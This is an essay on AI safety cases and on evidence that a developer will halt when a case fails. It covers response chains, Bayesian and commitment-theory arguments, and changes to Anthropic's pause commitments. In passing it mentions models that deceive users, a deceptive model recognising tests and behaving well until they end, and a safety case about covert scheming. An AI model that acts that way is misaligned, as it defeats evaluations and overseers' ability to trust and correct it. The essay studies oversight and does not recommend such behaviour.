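# Evidence that an AI developer will act when a safety case fails

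## What it means for a safety case to fail, and what the developer must then do

A safety case is a reasoned explanation of why a system can be used safely for a particular purpose, together with the evidence behind it. Nuclear operators, railways and aircraft makers have written safety cases for decades, and companies that build the most capable AI models have recently started to. OpenAI reported in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) that it had introduced safety cases, and that a model now needs one safety review before it moves from research to employee use and another before public release.

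Most of an AI safety case is about what the model can do, what it tends to do, and how well its safeguards work. These arguments are sometimes wrong, and safety then depends on the people who run the company. Someone must notice the error, tell those in charge, and persuade them to stop or withdraw a product that may be earning a lot of money. Whether they would do so is a factual question about the developer, separate from any question about the model, and the developer's promise is only one kind of evidence about it.

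### What a safety case contains

AI papers commonly borrow their definition of a safety case from the UK Ministry of Defence's Defence Standard 00-56. *Safety cases at AISI*, from the AI Security Institute, a UK government body that tests advanced models, reproduces the definition. A safety case is "a structured argument, supported by a body of evidence", and it must make a "compelling, comprehensible, and valid case" that the system is safe for one stated application in one stated environment. A safety case for an AI model therefore covers only its use by certain users, with certain tools and safeguards, over some period.

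Suppose a developer wants to sell access to a new model but worries that the model could break into a company's computer network without human help. The developer tests the model on practice break-ins, the model fails them all, and the developer releases it. The claim is that the model cannot carry out such an attack, and the evidence is the test results. The argument connecting them is that the practice networks resemble real ones, the testers gave the model a fair chance to succeed, and the model was not hiding its ability. The assumptions are the conditions under which this remains true, for instance that customers get the version that was tested and cannot give it much better tools.

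*Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) calls this an inability argument and sketches an example. The example treats the risk as unacceptable if the yearly chance of an event that kills 1,000 or more people reaches one in ten million. The developer leaves a margin for a year of expected gains from better prompting and surrounding software, and for some further training, and must write a new case once the model's gains use up that margin.

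Buhl and colleagues also put the burden of proof on the developer, treating a system as unsafe until someone has argued convincingly that it is safe. A case can therefore fail without anyone showing that the model is dangerous. It fails when a claim it depends on turns out to be false or is no longer supported. The model in the example might still be harmless after that, but the developer no longer has a good reason to think so. A company that carries on because nobody has proved harm reverses the burden of proof.

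### How a case comes to fail

The least damaging failure is a bad test result before release. Suppose a second team of testers gives the model better software to work with, and the model gets into the practice network. This shows the claim is false, but nobody outside the company has the model yet. OpenAI faced a decision of this sort in October 2026, when it withheld GPT-6.1 Astra after internal tests found more deception of users than in the model's predecessor, according to a Wall Street Journal report that the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*.

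Results are often less clear than that. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey of the science by more than 100 experts, reports that several developers announced in 2025 that a new model had triggered an early warning, or that they could not rule out a dangerous capability. They responded by adding safeguards. In effect, such a developer replaces the argument that the model cannot do the dangerous thing with the argument that it perhaps can, but the safeguards will stop it. This is legitimate if the new argument gets the same scrutiny as the old one, but a company in a hurry can easily fool itself at this step.

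Other failures come to light only after release. *Deployment Corrections* (2023), a proposal for how AI companies should respond to incidents, gives several reasons why testing beforehand will miss some dangers. The range of possible uses is too wide to cover. Some harms arise only when a model meets other systems or determined attackers, and some take time to develop. A deceptive model might also recognise a test and behave well until it is over. In the example, a customer might publish a prompt that gets the model past a real firewall. Buhl, Hilton and colleagues write in *How can safety cases be used to help with frontier AI safety?* that the incident team should then go back to the safety case written at release and check whether it already allowed for this kind of trick or whether the safeguards need work.

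A safety case that contains no mistakes can still fail later if one of its assumptions stops being true. *Deployment Corrections* describes a hypothetical company that, after a long period of safe use, raises the number of prompts customers may send each hour. Software that runs the model as an autonomous agent used to hit the limit several minutes into each hour and had to stop. Now it can keep going, start-ups sell it widely, and a political group uses it to destabilise a small country. The model has not changed, but its safety depended partly on the old limit, which the company raised as a routine change to the service.

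Lapses of this kind are probably the hardest failures to catch, since no single event marks them. The developer is also partly responsible for them. Stephen Barrett led an outside review of a safety case in which Google DeepMind argued that its model Gemini 2.5 Pro could not cause severe harm by covertly pursuing its own aims. The case relied on the model lacking certain abilities. The reviewers point out in *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) that some of these abilities, such as situational awareness, also make a product more useful, so the company was working to add them. They recommend that a developer state how long its case should hold and what observed behaviour would make it invalid. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (2025) likewise treats a safety case as continuing work, because threats, capabilities and the benefits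 of deployment change.

### What the developer can do about it

The mildest response is to restrict access. *Deployment Corrections* lists many ways to do this: blocking particular users, capping the number of prompts, filtering outputs, cutting the model off from outside tools, or serving only customers on an approved list. If the problem in the example is one published prompt, a filter may be enough.

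If the model has not been released, the developer can delay the release. If it has, the developer can roll back, which means withdrawing the model or returning customers to an earlier one. Neither step affects internal deployment, the company's use of the model in its own work, and a model that can break into networks is also dangerous on the developer's own network. So a more serious failure calls for stopping internal use as well. The strongest response is to pause training, for cases where making the model more capable, or running it at all, is dangerous. This order is rough, because how disruptive each step is depends on when the developer takes it. For example, delaying a model that nobody has bought may be less disruptive than restricting one that hospitals rely on.

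None of this fully works once a developer has published a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model and let anyone run it on their own machines. As the *International AI Safety Report* explains, sites that host the files can take them down, which stops casual users, but a determined person can keep a copy or post it elsewhere. The developer also cannot force a repair on those copies. Any halt must therefore come before release, and the developer depends on its tests having been right. For this reason, *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) stresses the choice of release channel and describes staged release, in which a developer widens access gradually and watches what happens at each step.

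### From warning to effect

Several people have to act between the first sign of trouble and the model being shut off. In the prompt-limit scenario, the company's security team learns of the misuse from press reports, and the team's manager tells the chief information security officer and arranges an emergency meeting. The team decides to restore the old limit, and engineers apply it to everyone except approved safety-critical customers. The limit stays in place for several months while the company tracks down the culprits. This response has five steps, and different institutions affect each one.

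1. Detect: someone sees that a claim no longer holds. Outside testers and auditors help here, because a developer may not search very hard for bad news about its own product.
2. Escalate: the warning reaches a person who can act on it. Safety staff normally carry it, and whistleblower channels exist for the times when a manager sits on it.
3. Decide: someone with the recognised power to stop the work uses it. This step turns on boards, safety committees and pause commitments, which are stated promises to halt if required safeguards are not in place.
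4. Carry out: engineers cut the access, restore the older model or stop the training run. Drills can show beforehand whether they are able to.
5. Hold: the halt lasts until the problem is fixed. A written condition for restarting helps, as does a board or outside body that checks whether the company has met it.

Commercial pressure discourages all of these responses. *Deployment Corrections* notes that a shutdown can break customers' products and drive those customers to a rival, and that careful companies may fear falling behind careless ones.

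All five steps must work for the response to succeed. If each worked nine times in ten, independently of the others, all five would work about six times in ten (0.9⁵ ≈ 0.59). These figures are illustrative, and real steps are unlikely to be independent, since the same pressure affects all of them. Failures would then tend to cluster in the cases where the developer has the most to lose by stopping. Evidence that one step works, such as a well-run incident team, is therefore weak evidence that all five will.

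The person making the decision needs to understand the safety case as well as have the authority to act. In *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*, Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) say that a good safety case used to show that the people behind it understood the risk. They doubt that it still does, now that companies decide in haste and AI systems can draft plausible documents. An executive who has approved a case without understanding why it holds is badly placed to recognise a result that breaks it. They propose a statement in which the decision-maker shows that they can explain, reason about, predict from, challenge and revise the case. They have designed tests of these abilities but have not yet tried them on anyone.

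### Why the argument needs a claim about the developer

The developer's character matters however good the argument about the model is. The inability argument, for example, holds only within its assumptions, and when the margin runs out, the developer has to notice and write a new case. The original case therefore relies on a claim about the company's future conduct, even if nobody has written it down.

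The outside reviewers of Google DeepMind's case make the same objection at more length. They argue that testing a model gives no assurance that the company will keep up its oversight, respond to new threats or resist loosening controls that cost money. They wanted defined escalation routes and a power of veto, and found neither in the published case. The AI Security Institute also expects a full case to include evidence about the AI company's internal organisation.

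The need for evidence that a developer will act grows as models improve. Buhl and colleagues expect that capable systems will eventually cross the dangerous thresholds, after which a developer must argue that its controls will contain the model or that the model can be trusted. An argument from controls depends on what staff do every day, such as reading alerts, reviewing the model's work and cutting it off when something looks wrong. In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) respond to a paper on AI safety cases that they read as suggesting that arguments from organisational culture matter only for systems of low capability. They find it more plausible that these arguments matter more as systems become more capable, since an opaque and powerful system has more need of a careful organisation around it. Their view seems stronger, at least while nobody can verify a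 model's safety by inspecting its internals.

Feakins and colleagues, who write from the tradition of safety engineering, judge AI practice by the standards of older industries. In those industries, a safety case begins with the design and continues until the system is decommissioned. Engineers keep a log of hazards and their response to each, and a named risk owner decides whether to accept the remaining danger or spend more on reducing it. On this view, an aircraft engine is safe to fly because of decisions made throughout its design, and a test flight without a crash is only part of the proof. AI developers instead tend to argue at release that they looked for problems and found none. This risks what safety engineers call paper safety, where the document merely confirms a decision already made.

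Buhl and colleagues recommend that developers commit to not deploying future generations of models until a safety case has passed internal review. They also recommend updating the case periodically and whenever something like a new jailbreak (a prompt that defeats a model's safeguards) appears. If the case assumed that the model refuses harmful requests at a certain rate, the developer should measure the actual rate in use. Neither recommendation covers what the developer must do about a model already on sale if the updated case fails.

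### Why a written policy is weak support

Developers most often answer that question in a frontier safety framework, a published policy on which dangerous capabilities they test for and what they will do when they find them. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, counted twelve of these in December 2025 in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). Nine set conditions for halting deployment and eight for halting development. Such promises have some value because they set a standard before the developer comes under pressure and give employees a commitment they can cite.

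Published commitments are weak evidence of what a company would do, though, because a developer that did not mean to stop could publish the same words as one that did. The wording also leaves room for judgement. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes a framework under which safety cases "may be updated if deemed necessary" after release, and asks for more detail on what would make an update necessary. It can also be unclear who would halt a deployment. The *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), a scorecard from the Future of Life Institute, a campaigning group, found it unclear which body inside Google DeepMind could do so independently of the executives. *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* (2026) argues for keeping the power to halt separate from the managers under pressure to ship, so that they cannot overrule it. A study cited in the *International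 AI Safety Report* found an uneven record on earlier voluntary promises, and there are still few outside checks on whether companies follow their frameworks.

California law has made these promises somewhat more binding. SB 53, in force since 1 January 2026 according to the National Law Review, requires large developers to publish a framework and comply with it, as METR's extracts from the statute show. But the developer still writes the thresholds and can change them. *Silent Revision* (2026), a study of undisclosed changes to these documents, reprints the changelog for the Frontier Compliance Framework of Anthropic, the company that develops the Claude models. Anthropic revised the framework on 2 March, 8 June and 24 July 2026, changing its risk tiers or thresholds each time. The threshold for models that automate AI research changed in both June and July. The changelog says the revisions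 better match the company's view of the threats, which may be true. But when the researchers collected their material, the earlier versions were missing from the portal that hosted the document, so readers there could see that the thresholds had changed but could not compare the old wording with the new.

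## How to weigh evidence about what a developer would do

Some evidence about a company is much stronger than its written promise to halt. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a belief when new evidence arrives, puts both on one scale. Let the hypothesis be that a company's leaders would decide to halt if a serious warning reached them. The formula is simplest in terms of odds, meaning the probability that the hypothesis is true divided by the probability that it is false:

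odds after the evidence = odds before the evidence × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is the probability of seeing the evidence if the company would halt, divided by the probability of seeing it if the company would not. If the ratio is 1, the evidence is useless because both kinds of company are equally likely to produce it. The further the ratio is from 1, the more the evidence should change an observer's estimate of whether the company would halt.

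### A worked example

Suppose an observer starts at even odds and then learns three things about a developer, one after another. All the probabilities in the table are invented.

| Evidence | Probability if it would halt | Probability if it would not | Likelihood ratio | Odds afterwards | Belief that it would halt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Published policy | 0.95 | 0.80 | 1.19 | 1.19 | 54% |
| Costly, documented halt | 0.60 | 0.15 | 4 | 4.75 | 83% |
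| Later withdrawal of the pause commitment | 0.30 | 0.60 | 0.5 | 2.38 | 70% |

A published policy of halting when a safety case fails is weak evidence that a company would halt, because most companies that would carry on also publish one. A legal duty to publish weakens the evidence further by making both kinds of company about equally likely to have one. The same law may still make a company more likely to halt by punishing it for breaking its own policy, but then the penalty is the reason for confidence and the policy itself adds little.

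The halt is much stronger evidence because a company that would give way under pressure rarely stops a profitable product and leaves records showing why. The first figure for the halt is only 0.60 because a willing company may never have faced a warning, or may have stopped without telling anyone. The second is above zero because companies sometimes delay a product for other reasons, such as poor quality, and say they did it out of caution.

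Withdrawal of a pause commitment is harder to interpret. The company may no longer intend to pause, or the promise may have been badly drafted and the company would rather not pretend otherwise. In 2026, for example, Anthropic removed a commitment to pause unilaterally.

The final 70% depends heavily on the inputs. An observer who started at 20% would end at 37%. One who started at 50% but thought unwilling companies stage convincing halts 40% of the time, instead of 15%, would end at 47%. So the calculation cannot settle whether a particular company would halt. But it does make people who disagree specify which input they dispute, and quite often that will be how frequently unwilling companies stage convincing halts.

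Each ratio must also take the earlier evidence into account. A company's blog post about a halt and a newspaper story that repeats the post are one piece of evidence. Counting the halt twice would raise the observer's belief from 83% to 95%, even though the newspaper story adds no new information.

### From a willing leader to a working response

A decision to halt is only one step in the response chain, so the 70% has to go in among the other four. Suppose staff detect the failure 90% of the time. Once they have detected it, the warning reaches someone with the power to act 90% of the time, and that person decides to halt 70% of the time. Engineers then carry out the decision 95% of the time, and the halt holds until the problem is fixed 80% of the time. These figures are invented too. The chance that everything works is

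0.9 × 0.9 × 0.7 × 0.95 × 0.8 ≈ 0.43

Each figure applies only to cases where the earlier steps have worked. The 80%, for example, covers only halts that a real warning caused and that engineers carried out. A company's overall rate of sticking to product delays measures something else.

The calculation also shows that better evidence about leaders' decisions would help most. If leaders decided to halt 90% of the time, the total would rise from 43% to 55%, whereas perfect engineers would raise it only to 45%.

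In *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025) found the same arithmetic problem on the technical side of the argument. They calculated that to be 95% sure of a small fragment of a safety case about cyberattacks, with just seven components, one must be 99.3% sure of each component. A five-step response chain would need about 99% confidence at each step to reach the same level, and few companies could show that for any of the five steps.

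Barrett and colleagues point out that their result holds for claims that must all be true, and that several different arguments for one claim might do better. A company can similarly build more than one route for warnings into its response. If a manager passes on a warning 70% of the time, a separate whistleblower channel also works 70% of the time, and the two fail independently, then at least one of them works 91% of the time.

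To see what the response adds to a safety case, suppose the technical argument is wrong 10% of the time. If the developer never responds, it continues with a failed safety case 10% of the time. If its response works 43% of the time, that falls to 0.10 × (1 − 0.43), or about 5.7%. To do as well through technical work alone, the developer would have to reduce the error rate of its arguments to 5.7%. This calculation probably overstates the value of the response a little, because it counts a halt as a success even when some harm came first.

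### When one fault spoils both the argument and the response

That figure assumes that the response works equally well whether or not the argument is wrong, which is doubtful. A company in a hurry may run too few tests, which makes the argument more likely to be wrong. It may also have too few people reading alerts and too little patience with people who report bad news. Engineers call it common-cause failure when one fault disables several protections at once. If the chain works only 20% of the time when the argument has failed, the probability of an unhandled failure is 0.10 × 0.80, or 8%. The response then reduces risk by 2 percentage points instead of 4.3.

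*AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (Dung and Mai, 2025) gives a starker example. If ten protections each fail one time in ten, all ten will fail together once in ten billion times when their failures are independent, but one time in ten when they only ever fail together. The paper lists seven conditions that could cause several technical methods for making AI systems behave safely to fail at once. One is that a developer is unwilling or unable to bear the "safety tax", the extra money or lost performance involved in making a system safe. A company that will not pay for thorough testing probably will not accept the losses from a halt either.

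AI tools can also make several steps fail together. If a developer used one model to draft the safety case, watch the system in use and summarise alerts for executives, all three jobs would share that model's blind spots. Using several models helps less than one might hope. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) cites an experiment in which Nogueira and colleagues compared programs that twelve models wrote for 224 problems. Programs from different models failed the same tests far more often than they would have if their failures were independent. A majority vote among five programs achieved less than half of the gain in reliability that independent failures would have allowed. The experiment covered only code, but it seems reasonable to guess that mistakes in safety arguments would cluster in the same way.

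The most useful evidence about how a developer would respond comes from times when the company was under strain. A good record of handling ordinary outages, when nobody gained by ignoring the problem, is a poor guide to the 20% or the 43%.

### Why promises to halt are hard to believe

Economists have an explanation for broken promises that applies to honest people as well as to those acting in bad faith. *Rules Rather than Discretion* (Kydland and Prescott, 1977) showed that a planner who makes the best choice at every moment can end up with a worse result than one who follows a fixed rule.

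One of their examples is a flood plain where nobody ought to build. If sensible people knew the government would never build dams there, they would stay away. But they know that once houses are there, the government's best choice will be to protect them, so they build, and the government builds the dams. The government does nothing foolish, but it would have done better if it had been able to refuse.

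In the simplest version of the mathematics there are two periods. Welfare, S, depends on what the public does in each period (x₁ and x₂) and on policy in each period (π₁ and π₂). The public's first choice, x₁, depends partly on the policy it expects later, π₂. A planner choosing π₂ in advance therefore includes its effect on x₁, which adds this term to the calculation:

∂x₁/∂π₂ × (∂S/∂x₁ + ∂S/∂x₂ × ∂x₂/∂x₁)

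The part outside the brackets is how much expected policy changes the public's first choice, x₁, and the part inside is how much that choice affects welfare, both directly and through what the public does next. By the second period, x₁ has already been chosen, so a planner choosing afresh leaves the term out. Unless the term is zero, the best plan therefore differs from the best later choice, which is called time inconsistency.

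A pause commitment has the same structure. Before any warning, a believable promise to halt helps a developer win over customers, recruits and regulators, so the developer may sincerely want to be a company that halts. When the warning comes, the developer has already had much of the benefit of that trust, and the losses from stopping are immediate. The temptation to break the promise is greater than in Kydland and Prescott's example, because their planner cares about everyone's welfare, whereas a company bears only part of the harm its model might do.

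The usual way to make a promise believable is to give up some freedom in advance. Schelling (1956), in *An Essay on Bargaining*, imagines a buyer who would pay up to $20,000 for a house but wants it for $16,000. The buyer makes an enforceable bet with a third party, under which he forfeits $5,000 if he pays more than $16,000. Paying $17,000 would then cost him $22,000 in total, more than the house is worth to him, so the seller can believe his refusal. But the seller might pay the third party to cancel the bet. A developer could similarly deposit money with an outsider and forfeit it if it ignored a failed safety case. An investor who wanted the model released would be a bad choice, because they might agree to waive the forfeit.

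Schelling also points out that a company's "right" to be sued lets it make promises that others will rely on. A developer makes its pause commitment more believable by giving customers or a regulator the power to sue if it breaks that commitment.

He adds that people who want a threat to be believed should leave themselves as little room for judgement as possible, because observers can see the loopholes too. The same applies to a promise to halt, but developers have mostly kept their room for judgement. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* scored twelve developers in late 2025 on their policy for stopping development when safeguards fall short. None got more than 50%, and eight got 25% or less. In its framework, xAI wrote only that it "may temporarily fully shut down" a system if the risks were "material and unjustifiable", and it is hard to imagine an event that would clearly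 break that promise.

Outsiders also need a baseline to check whether a commitment was kept. In 1950 the American agency that ran the Marshall Plan announced that it would give more aid to European countries with sound policies and less to the others. Schelling observes that because the agency had not fixed the original amounts, nobody could check afterwards whether it had changed them. Similarly, if an AI company never announced a release date, outsiders cannot easily tell whether it held a model back for safety or finished it late.

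### Signals that cost something

A costly halt counts for more than a policy because an unwilling company would find it expensive to fake. *Decoding Intentions* (Imbrie, Daniels and Toner, 2023), a study from CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, applies this idea to AI. It sorts costly signals into four types, following a scheme that *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms* (Quek, 2020) developed for relations between states. The types differ in when the sender bears the cost and in whether that cost depends on what the sender does later. The last column of the table adds an example of each type that involves halting.

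| Signal | When the developer pays | Company example from Imbrie and colleagues | A version that concerns halting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tying hands | Later, and only if it breaks its word | Publishing facts about a model's training data, performance and dangerous capabilities | A public promise with a precise trigger and a contractual penalty |
| Sunk costs | Now, whatever it does later | Investing in trusted hosting and test facilities | Building a laboratory to test for dangerous capabilities |
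| Installment costs | Over time, whatever it does later | Committing to real-time incident monitoring | Paying outside evaluators every year |
| Reducible costs | Now, with some of the money back if it keeps its word | Publishing impact assessments and internal audit results | A deposit that the company recovers if it halts when required |

Sunk and installment costs may reveal little about a developer's willingness to halt, even when they look impressive. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) explains why in a different setting, where the United States wants to assure its rivals that it would not use powerful AI to threaten their survival. A government that secretly planned to threaten them would gain at least as much from looking harmless, so it would incur the same costs and wait. Since it incurs these costs however it acts later, they give it no reason to behave better.

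The argument also applies to companies, but more weakly, because few developers are waiting for one decisive moment. A test laboratory also has ordinary commercial uses, so a company that would never halt might well build one. The laboratory improves the chain by making detection more likely, but it is weak evidence about what the company would decide next.

Tying hands works better in principle, because the penalty falls only on a company that breaks its promise. It deters a company only if the penalty exceeds what the company would gain by carrying on and somebody notices the breach, and neither is certain. *Silent Revision* traced 710 commitments through successive versions of developers' frameworks and found that 75% of the changes weakened or removed a commitment. The developers' own accounts did not fully identify 64% of the material changes, and did not identify 30% at all. They failed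 to fully identify 70% of weakenings, compared with 52% of strengthenings. The exact rates deserve some caution, because an AI model did the first round of coding and no second person coded the changes independently. Even so, a company can evidently loosen a promise without most of its audience finding out, which makes the loss of reputation smaller than it looks.

Reducible costs seem the most promising of the four. Quek's example is a government that builds bomb shelters before a war. The shelters cost money upfront but make fighting less terrible, so the threat to fight is easier to believe. A developer does much the same when it keeps an older model running and customers' software compatible with it. This spending makes a rollback cheaper but is largely wasted if the company never rolls anything back.

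The deposit in the table follows Patell and Guest's suggestion of placing assets in escrow, where a third party holds them until the owner meets its obligations. They warn that the idea has little precedent and that the sum may have to be enormous. A deposit of $100 million would not restrain a company that expected to make $1 billion by carrying on.

Quek tested how people read these signals by telling 1,707 American adults about a territorial dispute in which one country threatened war and sent a signal that cost it 0, 2 or 10 on a ten-point scale. Every type of signal made the threat more believable when the cost was high, but only reducible costs did so when it was low. The experiment measured what observers believed, and a signal can persuade people without being true. The participants were also judging imaginary countries, and an AI company's customers or regulators may well react differently.

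### What a track record can show

Past halts are attractive evidence because they cost something and have already happened. There is a simple formula for turning them into a forecast, Laplace's rule of succession. If a company has halted s times in n warnings, the estimated chance that it will halt at the next one is

(s + 1) / (n + 2)

The rule assumes that the company has a fixed but unknown rate of halting, and that before any evidence every rate from 0 to 1 is equally likely. With no warnings on record, it gives a probability of 0.5 that the company will halt at the next one. After three halts in three warnings, the probability is 0.8. To reach 0.95, a company would need 18 halts in 18 warnings, which would take 18 years if serious warnings came once a year.

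Even the 0.8 estimate holds only if the next warning resembles the earlier ones. Suppose the test result was clear in all three cases and each delay cost a few weeks of sales. The next warning may be a disputed result about the company's most profitable model, a week after a rival's launch. The three earlier halts would then be weak evidence, and it would be better to give each a likelihood ratio near 1 than to count them in Laplace's formula as comparable cases.

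The company may also have changed since then. Patell and Guest describe two ways in which a government's past restraint can mislead, and both apply to businesses. In a "power shift", a government becomes much stronger, and a penalty that once restrained it may look trivial. A developer with a hundred times its old revenue is in a similar position. In a "type shift", new people take over or the same people come to want different things, so a halt ordered by one chief executive is limited evidence of what the next would do.

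Schelling was more hopeful about small tests. He recommended splitting a large bargain into many small ones, so that each side could show, at low risk, that it understood the value of being trusted. This works as long as future trust is worth more than the gain from cheating now. For AI developers, that is probably true for most warnings and most likely to be false for the biggest one, when the company might lose its lead by stopping. Small halts are therefore fairly good evidence that a developer will make other small halts, but much weaker evidence that it will make one that would set it back badly.

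Outsiders also see a biased sample, because a company has more reason to publicise the warnings it acted on than the ones it ignored. If a company publicly halted after three warnings but privately overrode three others, its true record would be three halts in six warnings, and Laplace's rule would give 0.5 instead of 0.8. An observer therefore needs to count the ignored warnings before using a track record, and counting them usually requires internal records or accounts from people who were present.

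## Written pause commitments and how they have changed

Outsiders rarely see a company's internal records, but they can compare successive versions of its written promises. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy has the longest history. It was the first frontier safety framework when it came out in September 2023, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund on the blog of the research institute GovAI. Over nine versions of the policy, Anthropic has mostly replaced its promise to stop with a promise to report.

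### The promise and its exceptions, 2023 to 2025

Under the 2023 policy, if a model reached a certain level of dangerous capability, such as the ability to give real help with making a biological weapon, Anthropic had to have a matching set of safeguards in place. The company called these sets AI Safety Levels (ASLs), and ASL-3 is stricter than ASL-2. If the safeguards were not ready in time, Anthropic would pause development and deployment.

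The first version let Anthropic loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", for example if a clearly bad actor was building AI so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent, and AI would help to stop it. Version 2.0, released in October 2024, widened the exception to cover any case where another developer had passed one of Anthropic's thresholds, or was about to, without equivalent safeguards. Anthropic said that it would then press the US government to regulate. The 2023 exception might never have applied, but the newer one is more likely to, because rivals with weaker safeguards are common in a competitive industry.

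The wider exception was in a footnote. The main text of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) still opened by describing "a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without adequate safeguards.

Anthropic made some smaller changes to its Responsible Scaling Policy as the next set of safeguards fell due. Version 2.1 dropped a commitment to define the tests for each level before building models at the level below. Version 2.2 took effect in May 2025, the month Anthropic first activated ASL-3. It narrowed the ASL-3 security standard, which no longer required protection against sophisticated insiders stealing a model. Anthropic said that few employees could manage such a theft and that the dangers in question did not depend on it. That may well be right, but outsiders could not tell whether the analysis or the deadline had prompted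 the change.

### Version 3.0 removes the pause

By early 2026, Anthropic's models were close to the next threshold, which was the ability to do the work of an entry-level researcher at the company. Crossing it would have obliged Anthropic to make a positive case that it had dealt with the risk of models pursuing their own aims. According to its own log of updates (2026), Anthropic decided on 10 February that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the threshold. It added that ruling this out was getting harder and relied on more subjective judgement than it would have liked.

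Two weeks later, on 24 February, version 3.0 removed that threshold and the promise to pause. Anthropic (2026) gave three reasons in its announcement. Tests could not show clearly whether a model had crossed a threshold, which left the company with a weak case for asking others to act. Governments had moved slowly. The safeguards for the higher levels might be impossible for one company to achieve. The announcement cites a RAND report on protecting model weights, which calls its own highest security standard "currently not possible". Anthropic said it could have defined the higher levels to be easy to meet, but that this would have defeated their purpose.

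The new policy separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of what its rivals do from what it thinks the whole industry ought to do, and moves the strict safeguards into the second category. Anthropic also began publishing Risk Reports, which assess the overall danger from its models, and a Frontier Safety Roadmap, a list of goals it describes as public but not binding.

Anthropic then issued four revisions by July 2026. Version 3.1 stated that Anthropic remained free to pause whenever it saw fit, which permits a pause but does not require one. As of mid-November, the latest version linked in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) was version 3.4, in force since 8 July 2026.

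### What Anthropic still promises

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) contains several commitments that do not depend on what competitors do. The company will keep its ASL-3 protections, or better ones, on models that could help people with basic training make known kinds of chemical or biological weapons. It will publish a Risk Report every three to six months, maintain the roadmap, and announce any change to the policy on or before the day it takes effect. It will also keep internal channels for reporting breaches. A reader can check several of these commitments, but none requires Anthropic to pause.

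Two commitments to delay remain in an appendix, and both depend on what competitors are doing. They apply to "highly capable" models, meaning those that cross the policy's threshold for automating AI research. First, if Anthropic has such a model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close, it must delay until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. This duty ends once Anthropic no longer believes it has a significant lead. Second, if Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that argument, it must delay until its own safeguards are at least as good as theirs.

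Neither covers a close race in which at least one competitor is careless, which is the situation that worries most people. Both also require evidence about other companies' unreleased models and safeguards. Anthropic acknowledges in the policy that it will often lack this evidence, and without it the company has no duty to delay.

### Whether a lone pause would help

Holden Karnofsky, who led the work on version 3.0 at Anthropic, has been its main public defender. He mainly argues that if one developer pauses to build safeguards while the others continue, those with the weakest protections set the pace. The developer that paused also loses its ability to do safety research on the best models and to influence policy. Williams and Freund agree that this problem is real.

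But the old policy already addressed competition, because its escape clause would have let Anthropic continue when a rival was racing ahead. Removing the pause changed the default. As Williams and Freund point out, the company used to start from strict safeguards and needed a reason to lower them. It now starts from weaker ones and strengthens them only if competitors do the same or it has a clear lead. Doubt about competitors therefore now favours continuing, when it used to favour stopping. The competition argument justifies an exception, but it does not obviously justify reversing the default.

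The argument also assumes that a pause would not change how others behave. Williams and Freund think that a pause would have been a credible sign that Anthropic took the danger seriously, and might have pushed others to act. Nobody knows how large that effect would be. Every developer can also make the same argument about its rivals, so if it is good enough for one of them, none will ever stop first. Anthropic writes in its policy that the situation it fears, in which a careful developer pauses and careless ones overtake it, "has not yet arisen". A short pause would also set a developer back much less than an open-ended one, and the argument is a weak reason to rule one out.

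### Whether the old rule rewarded silence

Karnofsky's second argument is about honesty. Under the old rule, the company had a reason not to declare that a model had crossed a threshold, because doing so could trigger very expensive safeguards or a pause. The decision of 10 February fits this worry, since Anthropic had a stake in the outcome and made a close, subjective call in the direction that was less burdensome for it. That does not show bad faith, and Anthropic chose to publish a report on the model's sabotage risk anyway.

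Under version 3.4, the threshold for automated research is met if, among other conditions, Anthropic observes or expects AI progress at double its normal rate, probably because AI is doing the research. Doubling means two years' progress in one, so if a normal year multiplies the effective scale of training by 9, a year at the doubled rate multiplies it by about 81.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, put the acceleration at less than a factor of two. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from the models was low but found it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold in July. Zinner reports that, by METR's calculation, the figures in the private version implied a factor of 1.97. Most of the relevant researchers at METR and Anthropic leaned towards thinking the threshold had not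 been crossed. A rule that requires a company to stop at 2 but not at 1.97 puts great pressure on the people who measure the acceleration.

On 10 November, Anthropic told investors in a filing for its share offering that it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models. Meeting the threshold did not trigger an automatic pause, and Anthropic declared it met before its current models had clearly reached it, as Karnofsky's argument implies a company would. This is only weak support for the argument, because a company selling shares has a separate legal reason to disclose such things. Zinner found no announcement outside the filing.

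Critics draw a different lesson from the same incentive. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Zvi Mowshowitz discusses the argument that voluntary self-governance has largely failed if a company can't trust itself to measure capabilities honestly when a pause is at stake. The obvious remedy would be to have someone outside the company measure them. Removing the pause makes it easier for the company to declare capabilities honestly, but the declaration then achieves much less.

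### Whether it was ever a commitment

Oliver Habryka, who runs the non-profit Lightcone Infrastructure, argues that a company has not committed to following a rule if it can rewrite that rule whenever it likes. In his view, whether Anthropic would pause depended on whether its leaders thought a pause was a good idea at the time. He also says that Anthropic employees told him more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company.

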